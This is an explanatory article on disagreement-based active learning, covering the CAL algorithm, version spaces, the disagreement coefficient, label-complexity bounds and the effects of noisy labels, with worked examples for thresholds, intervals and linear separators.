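# Disagreement-based active learning: asking for labels only where consistent hypotheses disagree

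## What does it mean to ask only about disputed cases?

Active learning is a form of machine learning in which the algorithm chooses which examples a teacher will label. In ordinary supervised learning, someone first labels a random sample, and the algorithm then fits a rule to it. An active learner starts with unlabelled examples, requests one label, and uses the answer to choose its next request. The teacher is usually a human expert but can also be a laboratory experiment or a computer simulation.

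Asking only about disputed cases is attractive because labelling takes so much human effort. In *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, Hanneke (2014) gives the example of sorting web pages into news and everything else. A crawler collects millions of pages quickly, but a person has to read a page to label it. According to Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, 48,940 annotators took more than two years to label the roughly 15 million pictures in ImageNet. Many such labels are redundant because earlier ones already imply them. In practice, though, trying to avoid redundant labels doesn't always help. Hanneke reports a great many applications where active learning saved labels and about as many where the same methods gave no benefit, including some where they did worse than random sampling. These mixed results are why researchers want a theory that predicts when active learning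 will save labels.

*Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta's survey of the field, describes two approaches. An active learner can base its questions on natural clusters in the data, or it can choose questions that shrink the set of candidate rules. Disagreement-based active learning is a deliberately modest form of the second approach. The learner keeps every rule that fits the answers so far and requests a label for an example only when those rules disagree about it. The idea goes back to a 1994 paper by David Cohn, Les Atlas and Richard Ladner, whose algorithm is now called CAL, after their initials.

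### Inputs, hypotheses and errors

An input x is the thing to be classified, such as a web page, a blood test, or a point on a line. The theory mostly deals with two labels, + and −. A hypothesis h is a rule that assigns one of these labels to every input, and the hypothesis class H is the fixed set of rules the learner considers. Most examples here use one of two classes, thresholds or rectangles. A threshold on the line from 0 to 1 labels x as + when x is at least some cut-off z, and as − otherwise. A rectangle in the plane, with sides parallel to the axes, labels the points inside it + and the points outside it −.

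Inputs are drawn independently from a probability distribution P, which the learner does not know. The error rate of a hypothesis h, written er(h), is the probability that h mislabels a new draw from P, so a mistake counts in proportion to how often the input comes up. If P is uniform and the correct threshold is 0.40, a hypothesis with threshold 0.43 has an error rate of 3%, because it mislabels only the inputs between 0.40 and 0.43.

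Suppose for now that some hypothesis f in H labels every input correctly and that the teacher never makes a mistake. This is the realizable case. The learner has to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis whose error rate is at most ε. Here ε is the error rate the user will tolerate and δ is the permitted chance that the procedure fails, perhaps through an unlucky sample. Both are set in advance. The label complexity is the number of labels the learner must request to meet that standard, and unlabelled inputs do not count towards it.

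When a person supplies the labels, each one takes some of their attention, which runs out long before the unlabelled inputs do. This limit applies to a system that refers unclear cases to its operators, and the label complexity estimates how often it will have to interrupt them.

### The version space and the region of disagreement

After some number of answers, the learner holds labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). The version space V is the set of hypotheses that agree with all of them:

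V = {h in H : h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n}.

The region of disagreement is the set of inputs on which two members of V differ:

DIS(V) = {x : h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x) for some h₁ and h₂ in V}.

An input in DIS(V) is a disputed case. Outside DIS(V), all surviving hypotheses give the same label. The correct hypothesis f is one of them, so that label must be right, and the learner can record it without asking. A single hypothesis that gives a different label is enough to make a case disputed, so the learner doesn't take a vote or estimate confidence.

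For thresholds, suppose the largest input labelled − so far is 0.42 and the smallest labelled + is 0.47. Then V contains the thresholds above 0.42 and up to and including 0.47, and the disputed cases are the inputs strictly between those two inputs. A new input at 0.9 is certainly + and one at 0.1 is certainly −.

Suppose two rectangles in a unit square both run from 0.3 to 0.7 in height and start at 0.2 on the left, but one ends at 0.60 on the right and the other at 0.65. They differ only on a strip 0.05 wide and 0.4 high, which is 2% of the square, so the learner can distinguish them only by asking about a point in that strip. The full version space contains infinitely many rectangles, but once the learner has seen at least one +, it can quickly check whether they disagree on a new point x. It first draws the smallest rectangle around all the + points. If x lies inside, every surviving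 rectangle contains x, so its label is +. If x lies outside, the learner stretches the rectangle just far enough to include x. If the stretched rectangle contains a point already labelled −, no surviving rectangle can contain x, so its label is −. Otherwise the original and stretched rectangles both fit the data and disagree on x, so the learner has to ask for its label.

The region of disagreement in this example is a frame around the known + points. It usually gets thinner with each answer, but in some cases the region barely shrinks at all. Hanneke considers a learner of rectangles that has received only − answers. A single point counts as a rectangle, so for every input not yet labelled, some surviving hypothesis marks that input + and nearly everything else −. The whole plane is therefore in dispute, except for the few points already labelled. Another − removes only one more point, which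 has probability zero under a smooth distribution, so the learner keeps asking about every input it meets. The theoretical question is how fast DIS(V) shrinks, and later analyses rely on a measure of this called the disagreement coefficient.

### Where the version space comes from

The version space, the set of all rules consistent with the training data, is older than active learning. Mitchell (1977) introduced it in *Version Spaces* for Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. The method, candidate elimination, keeps a representation of this set and, when a new example arrives, removes the rules that conflict with it.

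Listing every candidate is impractical for most classes, so candidate elimination stores only the edges of the set: the most specific rules that still fit, which label as little as possible +, and the most general ones, which label as much as possible + without covering a known −. For thresholds, the two edges are the numbers 0.42 and 0.47 from above. For rectangles, the most specific rule is the smallest rectangle around the + points, but there may be many most general ones, because a rectangle can often extend further in one direction only by extending less in another. Candidate elimination updates the set after a label arrives, while a disagreement-based learner uses the same set earlier, to decide whether to request the label at all.

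### What random labels cost

To measure how many labels this saves, we can compare it with a passive learner, which gets labels for n random inputs and returns any hypothesis that fits them. A bad hypothesis, meaning one with an error rate above ε, fits a single random example with probability below 1 − ε. It fits all n with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). If H has N members, the chance that any bad hypothesis fits all n examples is at most N·e^(−εn), and this bound falls to δ once n reaches (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε.

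There are infinitely many thresholds, so ln N is useless for them. The number of different labellings the class can produce on a finite set of inputs matters instead, and the VC dimension d, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, captures that. It is the largest number of inputs that H can label in every possible way. For example, intervals on a line label the points inside them + and the rest −. Given two points, an interval can cover both, neither, only the left one or only the right one, which gives all four labellings. Given three points, no interval covers the outer two and misses the middle one, so intervals have d = 2. Thresholds have d = 1, because no threshold labels the left of two points + and the right one −.

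When the VC dimension d replaces ln N, the number of random labels that suffices in the realizable case is, up to a constant factor, (d·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε. If we ignore the logarithms, this is d/ε, which is the passive baseline. Halving the permitted error ε therefore roughly doubles the number of labels. Zhu notes that a class is learnable in this sense if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

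### How binary search changes the price

The baseline for thresholds is easy to check by hand. If the learner has a labelled input in the stretch of probability ε just to the left of the correct cut-off and another in the matching stretch just to the right, every threshold that fits the data has an error rate of at most ε. A random sample of n inputs misses at least one stretch with probability at most 2e^(−εn), so ln(2/δ)/ε labels are enough to keep the chance of a miss to at most δ. With δ at 5% and ε at 0.1%, that comes to 3,689 labels.

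An active learner can take the same 3,689 inputs without their labels, sort them, and ask about the middle one. If the answer is +, everything to its right is also +, and if the answer is −, everything to its left is also −. Either way, the learner can infer the labels of half the inputs. It then asks about the middle of the remaining half, and so on. After 12 questions it knows where the labels switch from − to +, and therefore knows all 3,689 labels. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) states the general rule that n requests are enough to label 2ⁿ⁻¹ inputs. The learner can then give the labeled inputs to any passive method and get the same accuracy as if it had requested every label.

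| Error allowed (δ = 5%) | Labels for a random sample | Labels with binary search |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 369 | 9 |
| 0.1% | 3,689 | 12 |
| 0.0001% | 3,688,880 | 22 |

To cut the error ε tenfold, passive learning needs ten times as many labels, while active learning needs only three or four more. Label complexity therefore falls from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε), an exponential reduction. Active learning still needs as many unlabelled inputs, so the reduction is worthwhile only where those inputs are easy to obtain.

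Binary search picks the most useful disputed case, which a disagreement-based learner doesn't have to do. Skipping the undisputed cases already helps a good deal. Hanneke analyses a simple procedure that uses half its labels on random inputs and the other half only on inputs that are still disputed. With 200 labels, the first 100 typically leave a gap around the threshold that holds about 2% of the probability. Only about one new input in fifty then needs a label, so the second 100 labels are enough to determine the labels of about 5,000 inputs. In general, n labels used this way do as much as roughly n² random labels, up to a logarithmic factor. This procedure fixes V after the first half, and a learner that updates V after every answer does better still.

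### Where the questions come from

The binary search above is pool-based, meaning the learner has a large collection of unlabelled inputs, can inspect all of them, and can ask about them in any order. In stream-based learning, the inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner must decide whether to ask about each one as it arrives. The disagreement test suits a stream well because it gives a yes or no for each input without ranking it against others. The distinction is not sharp in practice. Hanneke sets up the theory with a pool, but CAL goes through the pool in order, as if it were a stream.

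A learner may also invent its inputs, which is called membership query synthesis. For thresholds under a uniform distribution, this takes the least effort of any arrangement. The learner asks about 0.5, then about 0.25 or 0.75, and after ten answers it has located the cut-off to within 0.1%, with no pool to collect. But the teacher may be unable to label an invented input correctly. If the shares of the different white cells in an invented blood test add up to 130%, there is no correct diagnosis, and a doctor can only guess. Invented inputs can also fall where P puts almost no probability, so their labels barely affect the error rate even if correct. Most of the theory therefore restricts queries to inputs drawn from P.

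### When no hypothesis is perfect

The discussion so far has assumed the realizable case, in which some hypothesis in H is perfect. In the agnostic case, H may contain no perfect hypothesis, and the teacher's answers may be noisy. H may be too simple, as when the true boundary is a curve and H contains only straight lines. Or two inputs that look identical to the learner may have different labels, so that no rule can be perfect. The best hypothesis in H then has some error rate ν above zero, and the learner must achieve an error rate at most ε above that, or ν + ε, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

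The version space as defined above no longer works after this change. Even the best hypothesis contradicts some of the answers, so candidate elimination removes it, and after enough conflicting answers V is empty. With no hypotheses left to disagree, DIS(V) is also empty and the learner stops asking for labels.

Even one wrong answer can leave the learner with a high error rate. Suppose the correct cut-off is 0.3, inputs are uniform, and the learner runs a binary search. It asks about 0.5, and the teacher wrongly answers − instead of +. The learner discards every threshold up to 0.5, including the correct one, and never asks about that half again. It then asks about points near 0.75, 0.625 and 0.56, receives a correct + each time, and closes in on 0.5. It finishes with an error rate of about 20% and no disputed cases left to ask about. One such mistake would barely affect a passive learner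 that chose the threshold with the fewest errors on a few hundred random labels.

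## How does the basic algorithm decide when to ask?

CAL takes inputs one at a time from a stream and deals with each before looking at the next. At the start, V is the whole class H. Hsu (2010), in *Algorithms for Active Learning*, writes the algorithm as a loop, which does the following for each new input x:

1. Check whether any two hypotheses in V give x different labels.
2. If they do, ask the teacher for the label, and remove from V every hypothesis that gives x the other label.
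3. If they don't, record the label they all give, without asking, and leave V unchanged.

When the stream ends, the learner returns any hypothesis still in V. An inferred label never changes V, because every hypothesis in V already gives that label.

Dasgupta calls learners that will ask about any disputed input "mellow" and learners that look for highly informative inputs "aggressive". Query by committee, for example, also considers how much the hypotheses disagree.

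### Why the inferred labels are correct

In the realizable case, every label that CAL infers is the true one, because the correct hypothesis f never leaves V. The proof is by induction.

At the start V is all of H, so it contains f. Suppose V still contains f when some input x arrives. If x is disputed, the teacher answers with f(x), and CAL removes only hypotheses that disagree with f on x, so f stays. If x is not disputed, every hypothesis in V, including f, gives x the same label, so that label is f(x) and V doesn't change. In both cases CAL records the correct label and f is still in V when the next input arrives.

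The learner therefore ends up with a fully labelled sample after requesting only some of the labels. After m inputs, the version space V is exactly what it would have been if the learner had requested all m labels (Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv, 2015, *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*). The passive guarantee from the previous section then applies to whatever hypothesis CAL returns, since that hypothesis fits m random labelled examples. CAL never needs more labels than a passive learner that returns any hypothesis fitting its sample.

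The proof doesn't use the distribution P. It applies to each input separately, in any order, so the inferred labels would be correct even if an adversary chose the inputs. This is a stronger guarantee than being right 95% of the time on average. P does affect how many inputs are disputed, and whether a hypothesis that fits the inputs seen so far will also do well on new ones.

### A run of 1,000 points

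Suppose 1,000 points arrive, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the correct cut-off is 1/2. Say the first five are 0.83, 0.31, 0.92, 0.64 and 0.12. The learner has to ask about 0.83 (+) and 0.31 (−). It infers that 0.92, which lies to the right of a known +, is also +. It asks about 0.64, which lies between the known − and the known +, and gets a +. It then infers that 0.12 is −. It now has labels for all five points after asking for three.

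A new point is disputed exactly when it is closer to the cut-off than every earlier point on its side. To find how often this happens, let u be the distance of the n-th point from 1/2, which is uniform between 0 and 1/2. Each earlier point falls in the gap between the new point and the cut-off with probability u, so all n − 1 of them miss it with probability (1 − u)ⁿ⁻¹. Averaging over u gives

P(n-th point is disputed) = 2 ∫ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1/2, = 2(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)/n.

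This is 1 for the first point, 3/4 for the second, and very nearly 2/n after the first few. By the 1,000th point it is 0.2%. The expected number of questions is the sum of these probabilities:

2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1000) − 2 ln 2 ≈ 14.97 − 1.39 ≈ 13.6.

So the learner requests about 14 labels and infers the other 986 or so. Individual runs typically use between about 10 and 17 requests. Most requests come early, with an average of only 1.4 in the last 500 points.

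| Points in the stream | Expected questions, CAL | Questions, binary search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 13.6 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 18.2 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 27.4 | 20 |

Each tenfold increase in the stream's length adds about 4.6 questions. Binary search needs somewhat fewer questions because it can choose from the whole pool, but on long streams CAL needs only about 39% more.

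The same argument works for other classes. Wiener and colleagues consider the smallest subset of a labelled sample that determines the same version space as the whole sample. For thresholds, this subset has at most two points, the largest point labelled − and the smallest labelled +. A point that is disputed when it arrives must belong to the subset, because leaving it out would change V. When the points come in random order, the newest of n points belongs to a subset of size k with probability k/n, which is at most 2/n for thresholds. The general bound on the number of questions, in the next section, also depends on how quickly this probability falls as n grows.

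The reduction in label requests depends on the points arriving in random order. If the same 1,000 points arrived in order of decreasing distance from the cut-off, each would be the closest yet on its side, so the learner would have to ask about all of them. Its labels would still all be correct.

How often the learner asks also depends on the hypothesis class. Suppose the hypotheses are intervals on the line, and the correct interval contains one input in a thousand. As with the rectangles in the previous section, every point is disputed until a + turns up. The chance that 1,000 points include no + is 37%, and in that case the learner requests every label. Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, in *A general agnostic active learning algorithm*, saw this in simulations of a later, noise-tolerant version of CAL. Their learner requested every label during an initial phase, whose length was roughly inversely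 proportional to the interval's probability, and then asked much less often.

CAL keeps the inferred labels, even though they don't change V, because the inputs it asks about are not a fair sample. If the cut-off is at 0.1, 90% of inputs are +, but by the same calculation as above only about 59% of the answers are, so a method trained on the answers alone would learn from a distorted sample. Dasgupta describes this kind of sampling bias as the most fundamental difficulty of active learning. CAL avoids it by labelling every input, either by asking or by inference, so the learner can pass the complete sample to any ordinary training method.

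### Testing for a dispute without listing V

Most version spaces are too large to list, and Dasgupta and colleagues name the difficulty of keeping track of the disputed region as one of CAL's two main problems. (The other is that real data rarely allow a perfect hypothesis.)

The learner stores only the labelled examples and makes two attempts to fit them with each new x. It first gives x the label + and looks for a hypothesis in H that fits all the data, then repeats the search with the label − instead. If both attempts succeed, the two hypotheses are in V and disagree on x, so x is disputed and the learner asks for its label. If only one succeeds, every hypothesis in V gives x that label, and the learner records it without asking. In the realizable case at least one attempt must succeed, because f fits the data with the correct label. The rectangle check in the previous section was an example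 of this test.

If the learner keeps a hypothesis h that fits the data so far, it needs to run only one of the two fits, the one that gives x the label opposite to h(x). It can skip the other because h already fits the data with x labeled h(x).

Take linear separators in the plane, which are straight lines with + on one side and − on the other. Write + as 1 and − as −1. A line that separates the data exists when there are weights w and an offset b with

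yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every labelled example (xᵢ, yᵢ).

These conditions are linear in w and b, so an ordinary linear program either finds such a line or shows that there is none. Suppose the known + points are (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the known − points are (0, 3) and (4, 3). Here are three possible new points:

- (2, 2) is disputed, because a horizontal line can pass just above it or just below it.
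- (2, 4) must be −. If it were +, the point (2, 3) would lie inside the triangle of + points and also halfway between the two − points, so it would have to be on both sides of the line.
- (−5, 4) is disputed, even though it is as high up as (2, 4). A tilted line can put it with the + points and still keep both − points on the other side.

The third point shows that a disputed input can be far from the labelled data. We can see this by comparing the two fits, but not from any single line.

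The test relies on the fitting routine being right when it reports that no hypothesis fits. If the routine misses one that exists, the learner treats a disputed input as settled and may record a wrong label. Linear programs don't have this problem when a perfect separator exists, but neural networks do. *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling*, an early conference paper on the method, points out that finding the best weights for a network is NP-complete, so the time required may grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

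### The neural networks of 1994

The inventors of CAL nevertheless wanted to train neural networks. In *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) called their approach selective sampling and the disputed inputs the region of uncertainty. They noted that the error rate of any hypothesis that fits the data is at most the probability of this region, since such a hypothesis can be wrong only where consistent hypotheses disagree.

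A simple first approach uses one network that outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the learner asks about inputs whose output lies between 0.1 and 0.9. But this measures the uncertainty of one network, while the region of uncertainty depends on all the networks that fit the data. Training also tends to make a network overconfident about regions where it has no data. In one example, the + inputs filled two separate triangles, and the initial random sample missed the triangle on the right. After ten rounds of questions, the learner had still asked only about the left side.

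Dasgupta gives a numerical example of the same failure. The data lie in four groups on a line, and the two outer groups hold 90% of the probability. A learner that always asks near its current best threshold can overlook one of the small inner groups forever and settle on a 5% error rate, when the best threshold has 2.5%. A version space would still contain every threshold between the outer groups, so its thresholds would disagree on inputs from the overlooked group.

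To get closer to the real region, Cohn and colleagues trained two networks to fit the same labelled examples. The most specific network also had to label as few other inputs as possible +, and the most general network had to label as many as possible +. The learner asked for an input's label when the two networks disagreed. The method uses Mitchell's idea of storing only the most specific and most general hypotheses in the version space, but keeps just one of each.

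To push a network towards the specific end, they drew extra unlabelled inputs from P and trained the network to label them all −. For the general network, they used + instead. Too much of this training would outweigh the real examples, so they scaled each push in proportion to the network's error on the real example it had just seen. The pushes therefore weakened as the network learned the real examples.

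Two networks reveal only part of the region of disagreement, since another pair that fits the data may disagree on inputs where these two agree. If CAL relied on just these two networks, it would infer a label wherever they agreed, and some of those labels could be wrong. The 1994 method discarded those inputs instead, so missing a disagreement lost information but didn't add a false label to the training data.

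Cohn and colleagues tested the method on three problems:

- **Two triangles.** They compared networks trained on up to 150 examples. Selective sampling, in 15 rounds of 10 questions, gave consistently lower error than random examples or the one-network method. The one-network method was erratic, possibly because its initial sample sometimes missed a triangle.
- **A threshold rule with 25 inputs.** They compared six selective runs with 12 random ones. The curves they fitted to the results give an error of about 4% after 150 selected examples and about 13% after 150 random ones.
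- **The security of a small electrical power system.** Here a label says whether given loads risk an overload, and getting one means solving a slow system of equations. With 2,500 examples, of which the method selected 2,000 in a single round, the error was 4.21%, against 4.82% with random examples.

The 25-input result is the most striking, and Cohn and colleagues describe the improvement as almost exponential. The evidence for an exponential shape is weaker than the evidence for an improvement. An exponential curve fits the selective runs very well (r² = 0.995, where 1 is a perfect fit), but it also fits the random runs nearly as well (0.981) as the slower curve that theory predicts for them (0.987). The two shapes are hard to tell apart over such a short range.

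The reduction in error on the power-system problem is modest, about an eighth, and Cohn and colleagues report it as significant with more than 90% confidence. The earlier conference paper reported a larger reduction on a similar task, from 0.86% to 0.56% error with 3,000 examples. Using only one selective round probably limited the later result, since error on the 25-input problem fell as they divided the same amount of sampling into more, smaller rounds.

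Cohn and colleagues also noted that when a network has many hidden units, selective sampling may not start to save labels until the learner no longer needs it. So many different networks fit the data that they can disagree about nearly every input until the learner has already learned the rule well.

### What one wrong answer does

The proof that inferred labels are correct relies at one step on the teacher's answer being correct. When CAL asks about x and gets the correct answer, it removes only the hypotheses that disagree with f on x. If the answer is wrong, CAL removes f itself.

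One wrong answer misleads CAL, just as it misled the binary search in the previous section. In the run of 1,000 points, a wrong − at 0.64 would remove the correct threshold. The learner would then infer − for every later input between 0.5 and 0.64, so about 14% of its later labels would be wrong.

The learner also cannot detect that anything is wrong. CAL requests a label only when each possible label fits some hypothesis in V, so at least one hypothesis survives whichever label it receives. The inferred labels fit the surviving hypotheses by construction. The finished sample is therefore always consistent with some hypothesis in H, even if no hypothesis in H fits the true labels. A passive learner with all 1,000 true labels and that one mistake would very probably find that no threshold fits, which would reveal the problem. Hsu calls the assumption of a perfect hypothesis a potential "self-fulfilling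 delusion" in active learning.

Asking fewer questions gives the teacher fewer chances to make a mistake, but the risk is still too high. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 14 questions carry roughly a 50% chance of at least one mistake. An early mistake usually does the most damage, because the disputed region is still wide.

The questions also tend to fall on inputs whose labels are likely to be wrong. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (*Agnostic Active Learning*, 2006) describe most active learning strategies as "noise seeking" because they concentrate on inputs near the boundary between the classes, which are often the hardest to label reliably. A learner can safely discard a hypothesis after one contradiction if there is no noise, however it chose the question. It needs more evidence when labels are noisy, because a hypothesis that does badly on the inputs the learner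 asked about may still be the best one under P.

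## How many questions will it ask?

CAL requests labels only for disputed inputs, so the number of requests depends on how fast the region of disagreement shrinks. For thresholds, we calculated directly that the n-th point is disputed with probability about 2/n. Few other classes are that easy, so the general theory first bounds the error rates of the surviving hypotheses, then bounds how many inputs can be disputed by hypotheses with such low error rates. The second step uses the disagreement coefficient, which Hanneke introduced in 2007. We assume the realizable case throughout, with f as the correct hypothesis.

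### The disagreement coefficient

The distance between two hypotheses is the probability that they give a new input different labels. Let h* be the best hypothesis in H, which in the realizable case is f. The ball of radius r around h* contains every hypothesis within distance r of it:

B(h*, r) = {h in H : P(h(x) ≠ h*(x)) ≤ r}.

The disagreement coefficient compares the size of the region that this ball disputes with the radius of the ball. In the notation of Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of Convergence in Active Learning*, with the radius kept above ε, it is

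θ(ε) = sup P(DIS(B(h*, r))) / r, over all r > ε,

where "sup" means, in effect, the largest value of the ratio.

Each hypothesis in the ball disagrees with h* on at most a share r of the inputs, but different hypotheses can disagree with it on different inputs, and the region of disagreement includes all of those inputs. The ratio is 1 if the hypotheses all differ from h* on the same few inputs, and it can be very large if their differences are scattered. With θ = 10, if each hypothesis differs from h* on at most 1% of inputs, the region of disagreement covers at most 10% of them.

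A probability can't exceed 1, so the ratio is never more than 1/r and θ(ε) is never more than 1/ε. Radii below ε don't matter, because the learner can stop once every surviving hypothesis has an error rate of at most ε.

The coefficient θ depends on the class H, the distribution P and the correct hypothesis. The learner doesn't know the correct hypothesis, so it usually can't calculate θ in advance, but CAL doesn't use θ.

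### From the coefficient to a number of labels

We can now bound the number of questions CAL asks on a stream of m inputs.

1. After t inputs, V contains exactly the hypotheses that fit t random labelled examples, as it would in passive learning. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of them have an error rate of at most rₜ = C(d log t + log(1/δ))/t, where d is the VC dimension and C is a constant.
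2. The error rate of a hypothesis is its distance from f. So V lies inside the ball B(f, rₜ) and can't dispute more inputs than the whole ball does.
3. By the definition of θ, the next input is therefore disputed with probability at most θ·rₜ.
4. The expected number of questions is the sum of these probabilities. Since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m is about log m, the sum is at most about C·θ·(d log m + log(1/δ))·log m.

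Step 1 has to hold for every t at once, so we allow it to fail with probability at most δ/(t(t + 1)) after t inputs. These probabilities add up to at most δ, and using them adds only a multiple of log t to the numerator of rₜ, which a larger C covers.

To reach an error rate of ε, CAL needs as many inputs as a passive learner needs labels, which is of order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε. For that m, log m is roughly log(1/ε), so the bound becomes

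θ(ε) · (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) · log(1/ε).

The passive learner's formula has the same expression in brackets, multiplied by 1/ε. CAL's bound replaces that 1/ε with θ(ε)·log(1/ε). If θ stays constant as ε falls, the number of labels grows only with powers of log(1/ε). If θ(ε) is close to 1/ε, the bound doesn't guarantee any saving.

A correct bound can be far above the number of questions actually asked. For thresholds, with 1,000 inputs and δ = 5%, the expression in step 4 comes to about 137 before we multiply by C, while CAL asks about 14 questions. Much of the gap comes from step 1, whose general guarantee includes a factor of log t that is unnecessary for thresholds.

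### A sharper bound

The standard theorem improves on this. Wiener and colleagues state it in full, crediting Hanneke: with probability at least 1 − δ, CAL reaches an error rate of ε after a number of labels of order

θ(ε) · (d log θ(ε) + log(log(1/ε)/δ)) · log(1/ε).

The VC dimension d now multiplies log θ instead of log(1/ε). When θ is constant, the number of labels therefore grows only slightly faster than log(1/ε).

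Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010) give a short proof in *Active Learning* that shows where the log θ comes from. They study a version of CAL that works in rounds, first for a class of N hypotheses. Let Δ be the probability of the disputed region when a round starts. The learner collects L disputed inputs, asks for all their labels, and removes every hypothesis that gets any of them wrong.

A surviving hypothesis with an error rate above Δ/(2θ) makes all of its errors on disputed inputs, because every survivor agrees with f on the other inputs. It is therefore wrong on a random disputed input with probability above 1/(2θ). The chance that it gets all L inputs right is below (1 − 1/(2θ))ᴸ, which is at most e^(−L/(2θ)). If there are R rounds, L = 2θ·ln(NR/δ) labels are enough to remove all such hypotheses in one round with probability at least 1 − δ/R.

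The remaining hypotheses are all within Δ/(2θ) of f, so the learner can stop if Δ/(2θ) is already below ε. Otherwise, by the definition of θ, the region where they disagree has probability at most θ · Δ/(2θ) = Δ/2. The probability of this region therefore at least halves in every round, and after log₂(1/ε) rounds it is at most ε.

Suppose δ is 5% and H contains a million thresholds, so θ is at most 2. For an error rate of 0.1%, the learner needs 10 rounds of 77 labels, or 770 in total. The passive bound for a finite class, (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε, gives about 16,800 labels. For an error rate of 0.001%, the learner needs 1,343 labels, and the passive bound gives about 1.7 million.

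For an infinite class, the VC dimension d replaces ln N. The learner only has to remove hypotheses that are wrong on more than 1/(2θ) of the disputed inputs, so each round is a passive learning problem with a permitted error of 1/(2θ) and takes about θ·(d log θ + log(R/δ)) labels. A smaller ε requires more rounds but barely increases the number of labels in each.

Wiener and colleagues proved that when passive learning needs on the order of 1/ε labels, as it usually does, CAL needs at most a power of log(1/ε) if and only if the coefficient θ(ε) is also at most a power of log(1/ε). The sharper bound can still be too high by a factor of about d. For example, when the + inputs form k evenly spaced intervals, that bound grows like k². Their alternative analysis, which uses the smallest set of examples that determines V, gives a bound that grows like k.

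### Thresholds and intervals

Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the correct cut-off is z. A threshold is within distance r of the correct one if its cut-off lies between z − r and z + r. Each such threshold is wrong on only one side of z, but together they disagree on both sides, over a stretch of length 2r, so θ = 2. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz point out that θ is at most 2 for thresholds under any distribution, because we can measure the stretch on each side by its probability instead of its length.

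Suppose the correct interval has width w and isn't too close to 0 or 1. If r is smaller than w, any interval within distance r must overlap the correct one, and each end can be at most r to either side of the correct end. These shifts cover four stretches of length r, or 4r in total, as long as the stretches don't overlap.

Once r is larger than w, the picture changes completely. A tiny interval anywhere on the line now counts as close to the correct one. It misses all the true + inputs, which costs w, and wrongly includes a few others, which costs its own width. Such intervals can be anywhere, so every input is disputed. For w = 0.1:

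| Radius r | Share of inputs disputed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8% | 4 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 4 |
| 0.09 | 28% | 3.1 |
| just above 0.10 | 100% | 10 |
| 0.20 | 100% | 5 |

The coefficient is therefore the larger of 1/w and 4. It is 10 when the interval has width 0.1 and 1,000 when it has width 0.001. The class and the distribution are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from which interval is correct.

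This is why CAL requested every label in the previous section until a + turned up. A user who would accept an error rate above w gets no benefit from active learning here and could label everything −.

Narrow intervals also show that the bound can be far higher than the number of labels CAL needs. For w = 0.001, ε = 0.01% and δ = 5%, the sharper bound comes to about 175,000 labels and the passive formula to about 214,000, leaving out the constants. But when CAL runs on 214,000 inputs, it needs about 1,000 labels on average to find the first + and only about two dozen after that. The bound is so high because it uses θ, the largest ratio at any radius, in every round. Here the ratio is large only until the learner finds the interval, and after that it is at most 4. A large θ can therefore mean either that every stage needs many labels or that only one early stage does.

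### Linear separators on a sphere

Now suppose the inputs are spread uniformly over the surface of a sphere in p dimensions. The hypotheses are flat cuts through the centre, with + on one side and − on the other. We describe each cut by an arrow of length 1 that is perpendicular to it and points to the + side.

If the arrows of two cuts are an angle α apart, the cuts disagree on two thin wedges with a total probability of α/π. The ball of radius r therefore contains all the cuts whose arrows are within an angle πr of the correct one. Each of these cuts disagrees with the correct cut only on its own two wedges. But the cuts can be tilted in any direction, so their wedges together cover a band around the sphere, like a strip along the equator.

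A point is in this band if its height above or below the correct cut is at most sin(πr), which is about πr when r is small. In three dimensions, height is uniform between −1 and 1, so the band has probability sin(πr) and θ = π. In higher dimensions, more of the sphere is close to the equator. The squares of a point's p coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√p in size. The probability density of the height near 0 is about √(p/2π), and the band has a height of 2πr from bottom to top, so its probability is about

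2πr · √(p/2π) = √(2πp) · r ≈ 2.5√p · r.

The coefficient is therefore about 2.5√p, or 25 in 100 dimensions and 250 in 10,000. Hanneke shows that it lies between (π/4)√p and π√p for every p above 2.

In high dimensions, asking selectively saves few labels until the learner is already quite accurate. With p = 10,000, even cuts that are each wrong on at most 0.4% of inputs disagree somewhere among themselves on about 79% of the sphere. The saving becomes large only when the error rate is well below 1/θ. After that, each further halving of the error rate takes about the same number of additional labels, while a passive learner needs twice as many additional labels for each halving as for the one before.

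### When the coefficient stays bounded

θ can be large. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs, and for each of them H contains a hypothesis that differs from f on that input alone. Each of these hypotheses differs from f on only 0.1% of inputs, but together their disagreements cover every input, so θ is 1,000. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz show that for a finite class θ can't exceed the number of hypotheses, and this example is essentially the worst case. The star number s is the largest number of points that can each have such a hypothesis, and *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) shows that it equals the worst-case value of θ and of nearly every similar measure.

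In many natural problems, a few numbers determine the boundary between + and −, and the boundary moves smoothly as those numbers change. A hypothesis close to f then usually has a boundary close to f's, so all the disputed inputs lie in a thin band around f's boundary. When r halves, so does the width of the band.

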